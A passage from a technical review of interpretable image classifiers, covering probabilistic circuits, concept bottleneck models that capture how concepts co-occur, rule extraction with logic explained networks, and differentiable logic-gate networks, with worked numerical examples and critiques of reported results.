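| Learned circuit | 68.5% | 87.3% |
| Rule-written circuit | 23.5% | 68.5% |

The paper reports 68.52% for both the learned circuit before this stage and the circuit written from rules after it, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

No expert wrote the rules, so the gap is not evidence against expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that a two-layer circuit may be too simple for AwA2, but one with a product node for each combination can represent any distribution over these variables. The frequency table also fits the training data as well as any distribution can. The learned circuit's advantage must therefore come from how it handles combinations that are rare or absent in training.

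Chen and colleagues' other explanation supports the same conclusion. The rule-written circuit gave test examples an average likelihood less than 1% lower, but they argue that even a small difference may mean that it misses many combinations. This is plausible, because assigning zero probability to a rare combination hardly changes the average.

Missing combinations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The paper's sample animal has two colours, three surfaces, five body features and one limb type, which makes 30 valid combinations. With about 600 training photographs per kind of animal, nearly all of these should occur in the table. The gaps would matter mainly when the network assigns probability to wrong values. Chen and colleagues don't report how much probability falls on combinations missing from the table, a figure that would help settle the question.

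Rules that people write would leave fewer combinations of attributes uncovered. "Stripes and hooves mean zebra" doesn't mention colour or body shape, so it covers all 9 × 9 = 81 combinations of the two. A circuit can represent such a rule by leaving the other attributes unspecified. The experiments used only rules that specify every attribute, so they show little about how well more general rules would work.

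The circuit stayed fixed during joint optimisation, so the gains of 19 and 45 points came entirely from changes to the network. The loss at this stage uses only the class label, not the attribute annotations. The network may therefore have learned to output whatever attribute values make the circuit produce the right class, much as concepts can drift in a jointly trained CBM.

### Two kinds of explanation

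A most probable explanation (MPE) is the combination of attribute values that contributes most to the predicted class's score. In the three-rule example, class 1 gets 0.56 from (1, 1) and 0.14 from (0, 1), so the MPE is (1, 1). Chen and colleagues find the MPE by trying every combination, because efficient methods exist only for restricted types of circuit.

The alignment rate measures the quality of MPEs as the share of correctly classified inputs whose MPE agrees with the annotations on every attribute. It was close to 100% in all cases except the rule-written circuit on AwA2, where it was clearly lower. The lower rate fits the suspicion that joint optimisation changed what the attribute outputs mean.

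A high alignment rate is weaker evidence than it seems when attributes have several correct values. Any of the 30 valid combinations for the sample animal counts as aligned, and if the network spreads its probability evenly over them, the MPE has only about a thirtieth of that probability. The annotations on GTSRB, CelebA and AwA2 are also the same for every photograph in a class, so a network could match them by recognising the class first, as on CUB.

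A counterfactual explanation shows how the attribute probabilities would have to change for the model to predict the correct class. An algorithm starts from the network's output and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the correct class more probable. In one example, the model classified two digits as a 7 and a 4 and predicted 11. Changing the 4 to a 9 gave the correct sum, 16. Chen and colleagues' definition only maximises the probability of the correct class and doesn't penalise large changes, although they describe the changes as minimal.

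The correction rate is the share of misclassified inputs that these changes fix. It was high on MNIST addition and GTSRB and lower on CelebA and AwA2. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the search algorithm, but the definition itself may also be responsible. The class probability is linear in each attribute's probabilities, so its maximum always occurs at a single combination of values. Ties aside, each combination has only one most probable class. CelebA's 108 combinations can therefore produce at most 108 of the 127 classes, and even a perfect search could not correct errors on the rest.

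### Robustness to attacks

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that an attack on NPC's attribute network can change the class probabilities by no more than it changes the attribute probabilities. This is because the prediction is an average of fixed values P(y | a), and averaging cannot enlarge a difference. The same argument applies to any fixed table of class probabilities, including DeepProbLog's addition rule. The bound offers no protection when a single attribute decides the class, as in MNIST addition, where misreading one digit always changes the sum.

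RNPC, an improved version of NPC, keeps the trained network and circuit but combines them differently, in a way that works like an error-correcting code. Suppose an attack makes a no-entry sign look blue. The combination "blue, circle, slash" belongs to no class, so in NPC it contributes little to "no entry". RNPC counts it towards "no entry" because it differs from the correct combination in only one attribute. If combinations from different classes always differ in at least d attributes, RNPC can tolerate up to (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down.

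Chen and Zhao tested this on sums of five digits. Without an attack, NPC and RNPC were both above 99% accurate. When an attack could change each pixel of one digit by up to 0.11, NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%.

However, the data were unusually favourable because Chen and Zhao kept only digit combinations that differ in all five positions whenever their sums differ. This restriction allows at most ten classes. In ordinary addition, changing one digit can change the class, so d is 1 and RNPC can tolerate no errors. The same is true of the three-rule example, where RNPC would ignore the uncovered 0.24.

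RNPC's advantage also shrinks when an attack affects more attributes than RNPC can tolerate. On traffic signs it did no better than NPC, because attacking one attribute also made the network worse at recognising others. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network had learned to use one attribute as evidence for another. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in their data is white. Training on attacked images reduced the problem and made both models more robust.

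### Passing a correction on to other attributes

If a person corrects one attribute, NPC leaves its predictions for the others unchanged. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) addresses this with a circuit compiled from a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. After a correction, the circuit computes the probability of each combination of attributes without using the image. The model multiplies this distribution, raised to the power α, by the network's corrected distribution, raised to the power 1 − α, and rescales the result. With α = 0, the model is the same as NPC.

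On ordinary images, all the models Chen and Zhao compared performed similarly. On images turned upside down, the causal version beat the next-best model by 23 points on digit sums with one attribute corrected, and by 24 points on CelebA with two corrected. Accuracy on these images kept rising as α approached 1, where the formula ignores the image apart from the corrected attributes. The gain therefore came from the circuit's information about how attributes depend on each other. That information was especially reliable for the digits, because Chen and Zhao had generated them from a known causal graph.

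## How can a model represent that some concepts occur together?

When a person confirms that an animal has feathers, fur becomes much less likely. But a standard concept bottleneck model treats concepts as independent given the input, so if it had given fur a probability of 0.6, it would leave it at 0.6. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this independence assumption among the five most important limitations of these models. The assumption allows impossible combinations of concepts and forces people to correct related concepts one at a time. On the CUB bird photographs, Koh and colleagues had to correct several groups of concepts before they saw a large gain in accuracy.

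The joint distribution of feathers and fur determines how far the probability of fur should fall. The table shows three possibilities, each starting from the network's probabilities of 0.7 for feathers and 0.6 for fur.

| Joint distribution | Both | Feathers only | Fur only | Neither | Fur, once feathers are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
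| Strongest possible conflict with 0.7 and 0.6 unchanged | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Exclusion rule as a hard constraint | 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the two concepts must still have a 0.3 probability of occurring together, because their individual probabilities add up to 1.3. A model that fully enforces the exclusion must therefore also change the individual probabilities, as the semantic probabilistic layer does in the third row. That layer needs a written rule, but four other kinds of model learn the joint distribution from annotated examples.

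### Autoregressive models

Havasi and colleagues put the concepts in a fixed order and predict each one from the input and all the concepts before it:

p(c | x) = Πᵢ p(cᵢ | x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

A separate small network computes each factor. To make a prediction, the model draws a value for the first concept, passes it to the network for the second, and continues until every concept has a value. It repeats this many times and averages the class predictions.

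Suppose the model predicts feathers first, with a probability of 0.7, and the next network gives fur a probability of 0.05 if there are feathers and 0.9 if there are none. Before any correction, the probability of fur is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305. Once a person confirms feathers, it falls to 0.05.

Confirming fur instead is harder because no network predicts feathers from fur. The model uses importance sampling, which weights each draw by the probability of the confirmed value given the draw's other concepts. Of 100 draws, about 70 have feathers and get a weight of 0.05 each, while the other 30 get a weight of 0.9 each. The new probability of feathers is 3.5 / (3.5 + 27) = 0.11. With many confirmed concepts, few draws may fit them all, and the estimate becomes less reliable.

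Sampling concepts one after another is slow. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that an autoregressive model took 15 times as long as an ordinary CBM to process CUB's test photographs. To avoid the same slowdown in training, they trained the autoregressive model's task predictor separately, on the true concepts.

### Energy-based models

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, score the input, concepts and class together. The score is called energy, and it is low when the three fit each other:

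E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

The first term compares the class with the image, the second compares each concept separately with the image, and the third compares the concepts with each other and with the class. Only the third can represent a conflict between feathers and fur. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E), as in a factor graph, but trained networks replace the rules.

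In the example, the concept term is the negative logarithm of the network's probabilities, and the global term adds 2 to any combination that breaks the exclusion rule. The class term is left out, and both λs are 1. "Feathers and fur" then has an energy of 0.36 + 0.51 + 2 = 2.87, and "feathers, no fur" has 0.36 + 0.92 = 1.27. Once a person confirms feathers, only these two combinations remain, and the probability of fur is 0.17.

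With 112 concepts, there are too many combinations to compare them all, so during training Xu, Qin and colleagues contrast the correct combination with only a sample of wrong ones. At prediction time, they keep the networks fixed and let each concept take any value between 0 and 1. They use gradient descent to search for the concept and class values with the lowest energy, then round the result. When a person intervenes by correcting some concepts, a similar search is needed over the rest.

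This approach greatly increased the share of CUB photographs with every concept right:

| Model | Single concepts right | All 112 concepts right | Class right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 96.4% | 36.4% | 75.9% |
| CEM | 96.5% | 39.6% | 79.6% |
| Energy-based model | 97.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The gains were smaller on the other two datasets. On photographs of animals, the share of images with every concept right rose from 80.3% for the CBM to 85.4%, and on faces it rose from 45.7% for CEM to 47.8%.

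A table of each species' attributes would do even better than the CUB result. Looking up the attributes of the predicted species would get every concept right for at least 81.2% of photographs using the energy-based model's species predictions, and 75.9% using the ordinary CBM's. The higher joint accuracy therefore shows that the predicted concepts agree better with each other and with the species, but it does not show that the model detected more of them in the image.

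Xu, Qin and colleagues also report that after interventions, their model predicted concepts more accurately than the CBM and CEM but had lower class accuracy. They explain that the other two models have strict bottlenecks, so correcting a few concepts can change the predicted class a lot. In the energy-based model, the class term connects the image directly to the class, so a misleading image still affects the class prediction after a person has corrected the concepts.

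### Stochastic models

Vandenhirtz and colleagues represent dependence by a covariance matrix. Their stochastic CBM works with logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and can be any number. The network predicts an average logit for each concept and a matrix Σ that describes how the logits vary together:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), with p(cᵢ = 1 | ηᵢ) = σ(ηᵢ)

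N is the multivariate normal distribution, and σ turns a logit back into a probability. The matrix can be different for each image ("amortized") or the same for all of them ("global"). Because the likelihood has no exact formula, training averages over 100 random draws of the logits. Training also penalises dependencies between concepts to discourage the model from learning accidental ones.

When a person corrects some concepts S, the model chooses new logits η′ for them and shifts the average logits of the rest:

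μ̄ = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S)

A person's correction, such as "definitely feathers", must also be converted into a logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training predictions for a concept that is present and the 5th for one that is absent. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the model's logit for a present concept can already be above the 95th percentile, so the correction would lower it and push every related concept the wrong way. They instead choose the logits that best fit the person's answers within a region that holds 99% of the normal distribution's probability. This worked better than percentiles on CUB.

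In the example, the average logits are 0.85 for feathers and 0.41 for fur. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. For a single concept, the best logit within the 99% region is always at the region's edge, 2.58 standard deviations from the average. The feathers logit therefore moves to 3.42, and the fur logit moves to 0.41 − 0.9 × 2.58 = −1.91, a probability of 0.13.

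This change is much larger than the model's own probabilities justify. Numerically integrating the exact conditional probability gives fur a probability of about 0.53. The model had already predicted that feathers were likely, so learning that they are present gives little information about how high their logit is. Park criticises the method for conditioning on a chosen logit rather than on the person's answer.

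*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the covariance matrix to residual variables, which carry information that the named concepts lack, so correcting a concept also updates those variables. To set the corrected logits, the paper goes back to using Koh and colleagues' percentiles.

### Latent class models

Park's own model explains co-occurrence by a hidden category, or latent class. In his example, earrings and necklaces often appear together because both are typical of people who are dressed up, although neither causes the other. In a group where only some people are dressed up, three out of four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one out of four people without earrings. Among the dressed-up people, three out of four wear a necklace whether or not they wear earrings, so earrings don't help predict a necklace once the latent class is known.

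With K latent classes, the joint distribution is

p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ | k, x)

where πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to latent class k. Concepts are independent within each latent class but dependent overall. With enough latent classes, the formula can represent any joint distribution of yes-or-no concepts. A covariance matrix, by contrast, describes only pairs of concepts.

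A correction changes only the weights of the latent classes. The model multiplies each πₖ by the probability of the confirmed values in that class, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there are two latent classes for the animal example:

| Latent class | Weight before | Feathers | Fur | Weight after a person confirms feathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-like | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.57 / 0.59 = 0.97 |
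| Mammal-like | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.59 = 0.03 |

The probability of fur falls from 0.41 to 0.08. Unlike the stochastic model's update, this one is exact and needs no search or sampling. In Park's timings, revealing ten concepts for 512 images took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 seconds for the stochastic model.

Training needs no labels for the latent classes. Before it begins, an algorithm groups the training examples by their concept labels alone, and the groups provide the starting values. On CUB, one resulting class contains mostly Brewer's blackbirds, along with crows, cowbirds and other black birds from different families.

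### What a correction gains

Park compared the models on CUB, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but has only 10 classes. The concept labels for both CIFAR datasets come from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In each test, a simulated user repeatedly corrected the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. The table gives class accuracy before any correction, then the average over all steps.

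| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3% → 96.0% | 68.8% → 81.9% | 38.0% → 45.2% |
| Energy-based | 69.7% → 86.3% | 71.6% → 75.3% | 37.6% → 33.3% |
| Stochastic (amortized) | 69.9% → 98.0% | 70.9% → 83.0% | 38.2% → 48.5% |
| Latent class | 72.4% → 99.3% | 71.5% → 84.5% | 40.0% → 51.0% |

The averages on CUB understate the differences between the models, since every model except the energy-based one approaches 100% after enough corrections. After five corrections, accuracy was 96.9% for the latent class model, 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the hard CBM. Accuracy also depends on which concepts are corrected. In a separate run, five corrections raised the stochastic model to 87.9% when the user chose the most uncertain concepts and to 76.1% when the order was random.

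The energy-based model did worse on CIFAR-100 with corrections than without them, which fits the weakness that its own developers reported.

Park also measured the probability each model assigns to the complete correct list of concepts. On CUB, the geometric mean was about 30% for the latent class model, 0.01% for the stochastic model and 0.000006% for the hard CBM. The differences are large partly because CUB has at most 200 different lists, one for each species, and Park's model for CUB has 200 latent classes. A few answers can therefore almost identify the species. CIFAR's concept labels differ between photographs of the same class, so the smaller gains on CIFAR are probably a better guide to other data.

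The latent class model's lead on CIFAR-10 also depends on an extra loss that trains its task predictor on true concepts. Park tested all three models with and without it:

| Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Without the extra loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| Stochastic (amortized) | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Latent class | 82.7% | 84.5% |

When both models use the same loss, the latent class model is either half a point ahead of the stochastic model or slightly behind it, so most of its original 1.5-point lead came from the loss. The latent classes matter more clearly on CIFAR-100, where reducing their number from 200 to one lowered average accuracy from 51.2% to 44.8%.

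Park found that the stochastic model's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections on both CIFAR datasets. He attributes the drop to the large shift in the corrected logit, which can move other concepts in the wrong direction. The animal example shows how large that shift can be. On CUB, where a species' concepts almost determine each other, such a large shift may do little harm.

When correcting one concept also changes the predictions for others, a wrong correction can cause further errors. When the simulated user gave the wrong answer 20% of the time on CUB, the latent class model's average fell from 99.3% to 82.3%, slightly below the hard CBM's 83.0%. Park then changed the update to allow for errors. If the user is wrong with probability ε, a latent class in which feathers have probability p produces the answer "feathers" with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With this update, an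 answer that contradicts several others changes the weights only a little. The average rose to 93.7%, but the method requires an estimate of how often users are wrong.

### Graphs that a designer supplies

The four models above learn which concepts depend on each other, and a designer cannot specify these dependencies directly. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build the dependencies into the network. Their system, CREAM, starts from a reasoning graph whose edges connect concepts to each other and to classes. For photographs of clothing, edges run from "clothes" to "tops" and from "tops" to the classes "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt".

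CREAM enforces the graph with masks, which are tables of ones and zeros that multiply the network's weights. The network first computes a separate hidden value z for each concept from the image. In the simplest version, with an edge from feathers to fur, the logit of fur is

ℓ_fur = w₁ z_fur + w₂ z_feathers + b

Without an edge between feathers and fur, the mask sets w₂ to zero, so the hidden value for feathers cannot affect fur. A second mask likewise sets the weight between a concept and a class to zero when no edge links them. CREAM can also add a side channel that gives the class prediction more information from the input.

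Kalampalikis and colleagues use the same kind of graph to describe the concept dependencies of earlier models. The standard CBM has no edges between concepts. The autoregressive model has an edge from each concept to every later one, and the stochastic model has edges in both directions.

An edge is much weaker than a logical rule. The rule "feathers or fur, not both" determines which combinations are allowed, whereas an edge only permits feathers to influence fur. Training sets the weight w₂, which can become negative, so that feathers count against fur, but can also become positive or stay near zero. A missing edge does give a firm guarantee, because it rules out influence along that path. A logical rule usually gives no such guarantee, since it restricts the outputs without restricting how the network computes them.

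CREAM does have one component that works like a rule. Designers can declare a group of concepts mutually exclusive, and a softmax function then makes their probabilities add up to 1. With logits of 0.85 for feathers and 0.41 for fur, the softmax gives 0.61 and 0.39, the same values as the semantic probabilistic layer with the exclusion rule. It also has the same drawback, because the probabilities still add up to 1 for a frog, which has neither feathers nor fur.

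Exclusive groups reduce the number of interventions needed, because choosing one value switches off the others. CUB's 112 concepts form 27 such groups, including one for tail colour. Correcting about 20 groups improved class accuracy as much as correcting almost 90 single concepts. Twenty groups contain 83 concepts on average, so nearly all of this saving comes from setting several concepts at once.

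The graph did not clearly improve accuracy. On CUB, without the side channel, CREAM classified 71.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary CBM, 70.6% for the stochastic model and 67.0% for the autoregressive one. Its concept accuracy was 85.7%, above the CBM's 80.9% but below the autoregressive model's 94.2%. The CBM's concept accuracy is far below the 96% to 97% that other researchers report for CUB, so the differences between models may be due to the training set-up as much as the graph.

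An algorithm can also build the graph by searching the data for causal relations. Kalampalikis and colleagues tried this on a model that detects smiles in photographs of faces from seven concepts, such as "high cheekbones". Class accuracy was 79.6% with the discovered graph and 80.9% with their own graph, a difference within the variation between training runs.

Edges in CREAM's graph start from a concept's hidden value, not its predicted value, so spreading a correction takes an extra step. After a person confirms feathers, the model computes the z_feathers that would have produced the corrected probability, then uses it to recompute fur. This requires a single hidden value per concept and does not work for concepts that are strictly 0 or 1.

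Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this procedure on the clothing photographs by correcting "clothes" and "goods", which affect the class only through other concepts. Class accuracy hardly changed. They suspect that the backward step has numerical problems and that each concept depends mainly on its own hidden value. If the second suspicion is right, the trained model makes little use of the influence that concepts are allowed to have on each other.

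## How can a network learn one set of rules for each class?

A logical rule specifies how concepts combine to determine a class, which the edges in CREAM's graph do not. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda et al., 2025) gives the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on its surroundings. If we ignore other animals with such fur, the rule is "arctic fox if and only if white fur or brown fur, but not both". When nobody has written such a rule, a network can learn it from examples. Some methods train a task predictor and then extract a rule from it, while others build the task predictor from logical operations. Both give each class one rule that applies to every input.

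### Logic Explained Networks

A Logic Explained Network (LEN) takes concept values between 0 and 1 and outputs class scores, along with a formula for each class. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes two main uses. A LEN can be the task predictor of a concept bottleneck model, in which case the formulas explain its own decisions. It can also run alongside another classifier and learn to copy that classifier's outputs, but then the formulas describe the classifier only as accurately as the LEN copies it. The formulas can reveal faults in the training data. For example, "wolf if and only if snow and tree" would suggest that most of the wolves were photographed in snowy woods.

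When the LEN is itself the classifier, its formulas don't match its predictions perfectly because of the way they are extracted. Ciravegna and colleagues write that the formulas "will perfectly match the classifier predictions", but later measurements of fidelity, the rate at which the rule and the network agree, were lower. *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) reports a fidelity of 52% to 77% for the ψ network, an early LEN, and 79% to 99.9% for the improved version it introduces.

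### The entropy-based layer

The improved version begins with a special layer that limits how many concepts each class can use. Every class has its own copy of the layer, which works in four steps:

1. Relevance. Each concept j has a set of weights Wⱼ that connect it to the next neurons. Its relevance score γⱼ is the sum of their absolute values.
2. Competition. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1: αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ). A low temperature τ gives nearly everything to the top concept.
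3. Rescaling. The layer divides each share by the largest one, which gives α̃ⱼ, and multiplies the concept's value by the result. The most relevant concept keeps its full value.
4. Output. The rescaled values pass through an ordinary linear layer and then the rest of the network.

Training minimises the usual classification loss plus λ Σ H(α), where the sum runs over the classes and H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ is the entropy of a class's shares. Entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all concepts have equal shares. The penalty therefore pushes each class towards a few concepts, while the classification loss preserves those needed to classify accurately.

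Suppose that white fur, brown fur and a tail have relevance scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and that τ is 0.7. The rescaled shares are 1, 0.87 and 0.12. The rule includes only concepts with a rescaled share of at least 0.5, so it leaves out the tail. In general, the rule includes a concept if its relevance score is within 0.69τ of the highest.

A simpler penalty on the size of the weights is less selective than the entropy penalty. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021), a longer version of the same paper, compares the two on a toy problem with four features. One class depends only on whether exactly one of the first two features is present. With the simpler penalty, the irrelevant third feature kept a rescaled share of about 0.99. The entropy penalty reduced the shares of irrelevant features to almost zero.

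### From a truth table to a rule

To extract a rule, Barbiero and colleagues run examples through the trained network and round the relevant concepts and the class output to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The rounded values form a truth table. Four photographs could give the following:

| Photograph | White fur | Brown fur | Output for "arctic fox" | Rounded concepts | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
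| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Each row with an output of 1 becomes a conjunction. Photograph 1 gives "white fur and not brown fur", and photograph 2 gives "brown fur and not white fur". Joining these with "or" gives the rule for the class. This form, an "or" of several "ands", is called disjunctive normal form. The rule holds when exactly one of the two concepts is present, a condition that a linear task predictor cannot represent.

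Real tables have many more rows. Barbiero and colleagues rank the conjunctions by how many examples each one covers, then add them to the rule one by one as long as this improves the rule's accuracy on held-out examples. Standard algorithms can shorten the rule, for instance from "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

The rule can differ from the network for three reasons. First, the rule omits the tail, but the network still receives it at 12% of its value. Second, rounding discards information. A fifth photograph with white fur at 0.55 and brown fur at 0.45 would round to the same concepts as photograph 1, but the network might output 0.4 for it. No formula over the two rounded concepts could then match the network on both photographs. Third, the rule is false for any combination of concepts that never occurs in the examples, whatever the network would output.

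The procedure selects conjunctions for their agreement with the true labels rather than with the network, which introduces another difference. If the network regularly mistakes some kind of dog for an arctic fox, the conjunction that describes this mistake makes the rule less accurate. The procedure therefore tends to leave it out, even though someone checking the network for errors would want to see it.

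### How closely the extracted rules match

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The MIMIC-II task is to predict whether a patient survives, using 90 features from intensive-care records. The V-Dem task is to recognise electoral democracies from 82 indices, using data on 202 countries. The MNIST task is to tell odd from even digits, with the ten digits as concepts, and the CUB task is to recognise species using 108 concepts. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a rule's positive predictions that are correct with the share of the class's members that the rule finds.

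| | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 79.1% | 94.5% | 99.8% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy of an ordinary network | 77.8% | 94.5% | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| F1 score of the extracted rules | 66.9% | 89.9% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Fidelity of the rules | 79.1% | 90.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Terms per rule | 3.5 | 3.1 | 50 | 3.7 |
| Fidelity of the ψ network's rules | 51.6% | 69.7% | 65.7% | 77.3% |

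The special layer barely reduces accuracy. (Both accuracies on CUB are far above the 82.5% of Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier, so the two set-ups are not comparable.) The rules are less successful when the task is hard. On MIMIC-II, the rule and the network give different predictions for about one patient in five. According to one extracted rule, a patient recovers if and only if they have no liver disease, stroke or cancer. This rule uses only three of the 90 features and omits age, which a decision tree trained on the same data used. The network probably relies on more features than the rule includes.

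The 99.9% fidelity on CUB may be less impressive than it looks. Each species' rule should be false for about 199 of every 200 photographs, so if every pair of species and photograph counts equally, a rule that was always false would agree with the network 99.5% of the time. The paper does not specify how it counts, but the ψ network's fidelity of 77.3% is close to its F1 score of 76.1%, which suggests a stricter measure than plain agreement.

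The 50 terms on MNIST come from spelling out, for each of five digits, that that digit is present and the other nine are absent. If the procedure used the concept–concept rule that an image shows exactly one digit, "1 or 3 or 5 or 7 or 9" would be enough.

The rules also vary between training runs. When Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on five different splits of the data, the average similarity of the concepts in the rules was 29% on MIMIC-II and 36% on CUB. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore produce quite different explanations for the same class.

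People who need a rule that the classifier follows exactly can use a model that is itself a set of rules. Bayesian Rule Lists, which choose from a pool of simple candidate rules, had higher F1 scores than the extracted rules on all four tasks. But their rules averaged between 58 and 1,352 terms on the first three tasks, and on CUB they took about three days to learn, compared with three minutes for the entropy-based network.

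The entropy-based layer also works with concepts that nobody has named in advance. In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) attach it to networks that process graphs such as molecules, where the concepts are clusters of similar nodes. A person must then inspect and name each cluster before anyone can interpret the rules.

### Logic gates as trainable parts

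A logic gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include "and", "or", "exclusive-or" and "if, then", as well as gates that copy one input or always return the same answer.

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) introduced a way to learn which gate each neuron should use. Each neuron has 16 weights that add up to 1, one per gate, and outputs the weighted average of the fuzzy gates' outputs. The fuzzy "exclusive-or" of a and b, for example, is a + b − 2ab. If a neuron has a weight of 0.6 on "exclusive-or" and 0.4 on "or", and its inputs are white fur at 0.9 and brown fur at 0.2, the two gates output 0.74 and 0.92, so the neuron outputs 0.81.

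After training, each neuron becomes the single gate with the highest weight. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls the network "soft" before this step and "discrete" after it. The discrete network computes exactly the logic formed by its gates, but it can behave differently from the trained soft network.

In an example from *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), a neuron has a weight of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "or". Keeping only the gate with the highest weight turns the neuron into "A", which outputs 0 for (0,1). *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) links such mismatches to a drop in accuracy. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that the standard procedure chooses gates by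 their learned probability rather than their effect on the task.

### LogicCBMs

Vemuri and colleagues place one layer of such neurons between the concepts and the classes of a concept bottleneck model. Each neuron receives a random pair of concepts, because random pairs worked as well as learned ones. On CUB, the model has 312 concepts and 250 neurons.

Their neurons output the largest of the 16 weighted values instead of the average, and the paper describes no step that makes the neurons discrete after training. The gate that determines the output can therefore change with the input. The neuron with weights of 0.6 on "exclusive-or" and 0.4 on "or" outputs 0.6 for an animal with only white fur. For an animal with both colours, "exclusive-or" gives 0 and "or" gives 0.4, so the neuron outputs 0.4. Reading it as "white fur or brown fur, not both" is only approximately right, unless nearly all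 the weight is on one gate.

A linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs, so a class can use many pairs of concepts and classes can share them. For example, "grey primary colour or olive belly, but not both" counts towards the grasshopper sparrow. Like any linear task predictor, the weighted sum does not show which combinations are sufficient for the class, although Vemuri and colleagues call it a logic formula.

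The layer can represent "exactly one of these two concepts" only if the two are in the same pair. 312 concepts form 48,516 possible pairs, so 250 random pairs cover about 0.5% of them.

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with a linear task predictor | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| CBM with an extra hidden layer | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
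| LogicCBM, 8 simplest gates | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |
| Linear CBM fine-tuned with the logic layer | 79.2% | 89.6% | 65.9% |

LogicCBM is the most accurate model on all three datasets, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from logical relations between concepts. Removing the more complex gates reduced accuracy sharply, which suggests that logic matters, but on CUB the reduced model also did much worse than an ordinary CBM, which uses only single concepts. The remaining eight gates can still pass on single concepts, so missing logic cannot explain that gap. It might instead come from having fewer neurons than concepts or from a harder training problem.

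For the last row, Vemuri and colleagues added the logic layer to a trained CBM as a second output and continued training. The description suggests that the figures are for the original linear output. If so, most of the gain on CUB and CIFAR-100 does not require gates at prediction time.

Raising the weight on the concept loss from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered LogicCBM's accuracy on CUB from 81.6% to 47.2%. One possible reason is that the model's high accuracy depends on letting the concepts differ from their annotated meaning. If so, the gates would combine something other than the named properties.

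The best evidence that the gates can learn real rules comes from artificial data. In CLEVR-Logic, images contain simple objects such as spheres and cones, and a formula defines each class. LogicCBM recovered all three reported formulas, including "not (c₁ exclusive-or c₂), and c₃", and made no errors. The gates in these models are the class outputs, with no linear layer after them, so the learned formula can describe the whole task predictor. The problems were small, with four kinds of object and 15 neurons per layer.

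Vemuri and colleagues also compared LogicCBM with the ψ network, using CUB's annotated concepts as inputs. LogicCBM reached 64% and the ψ network 51%. The comparison did not include the entropy-based network, whose rules had matched its predictions much better than the ψ network's rules had matched its own.

### Neural Logic Networks

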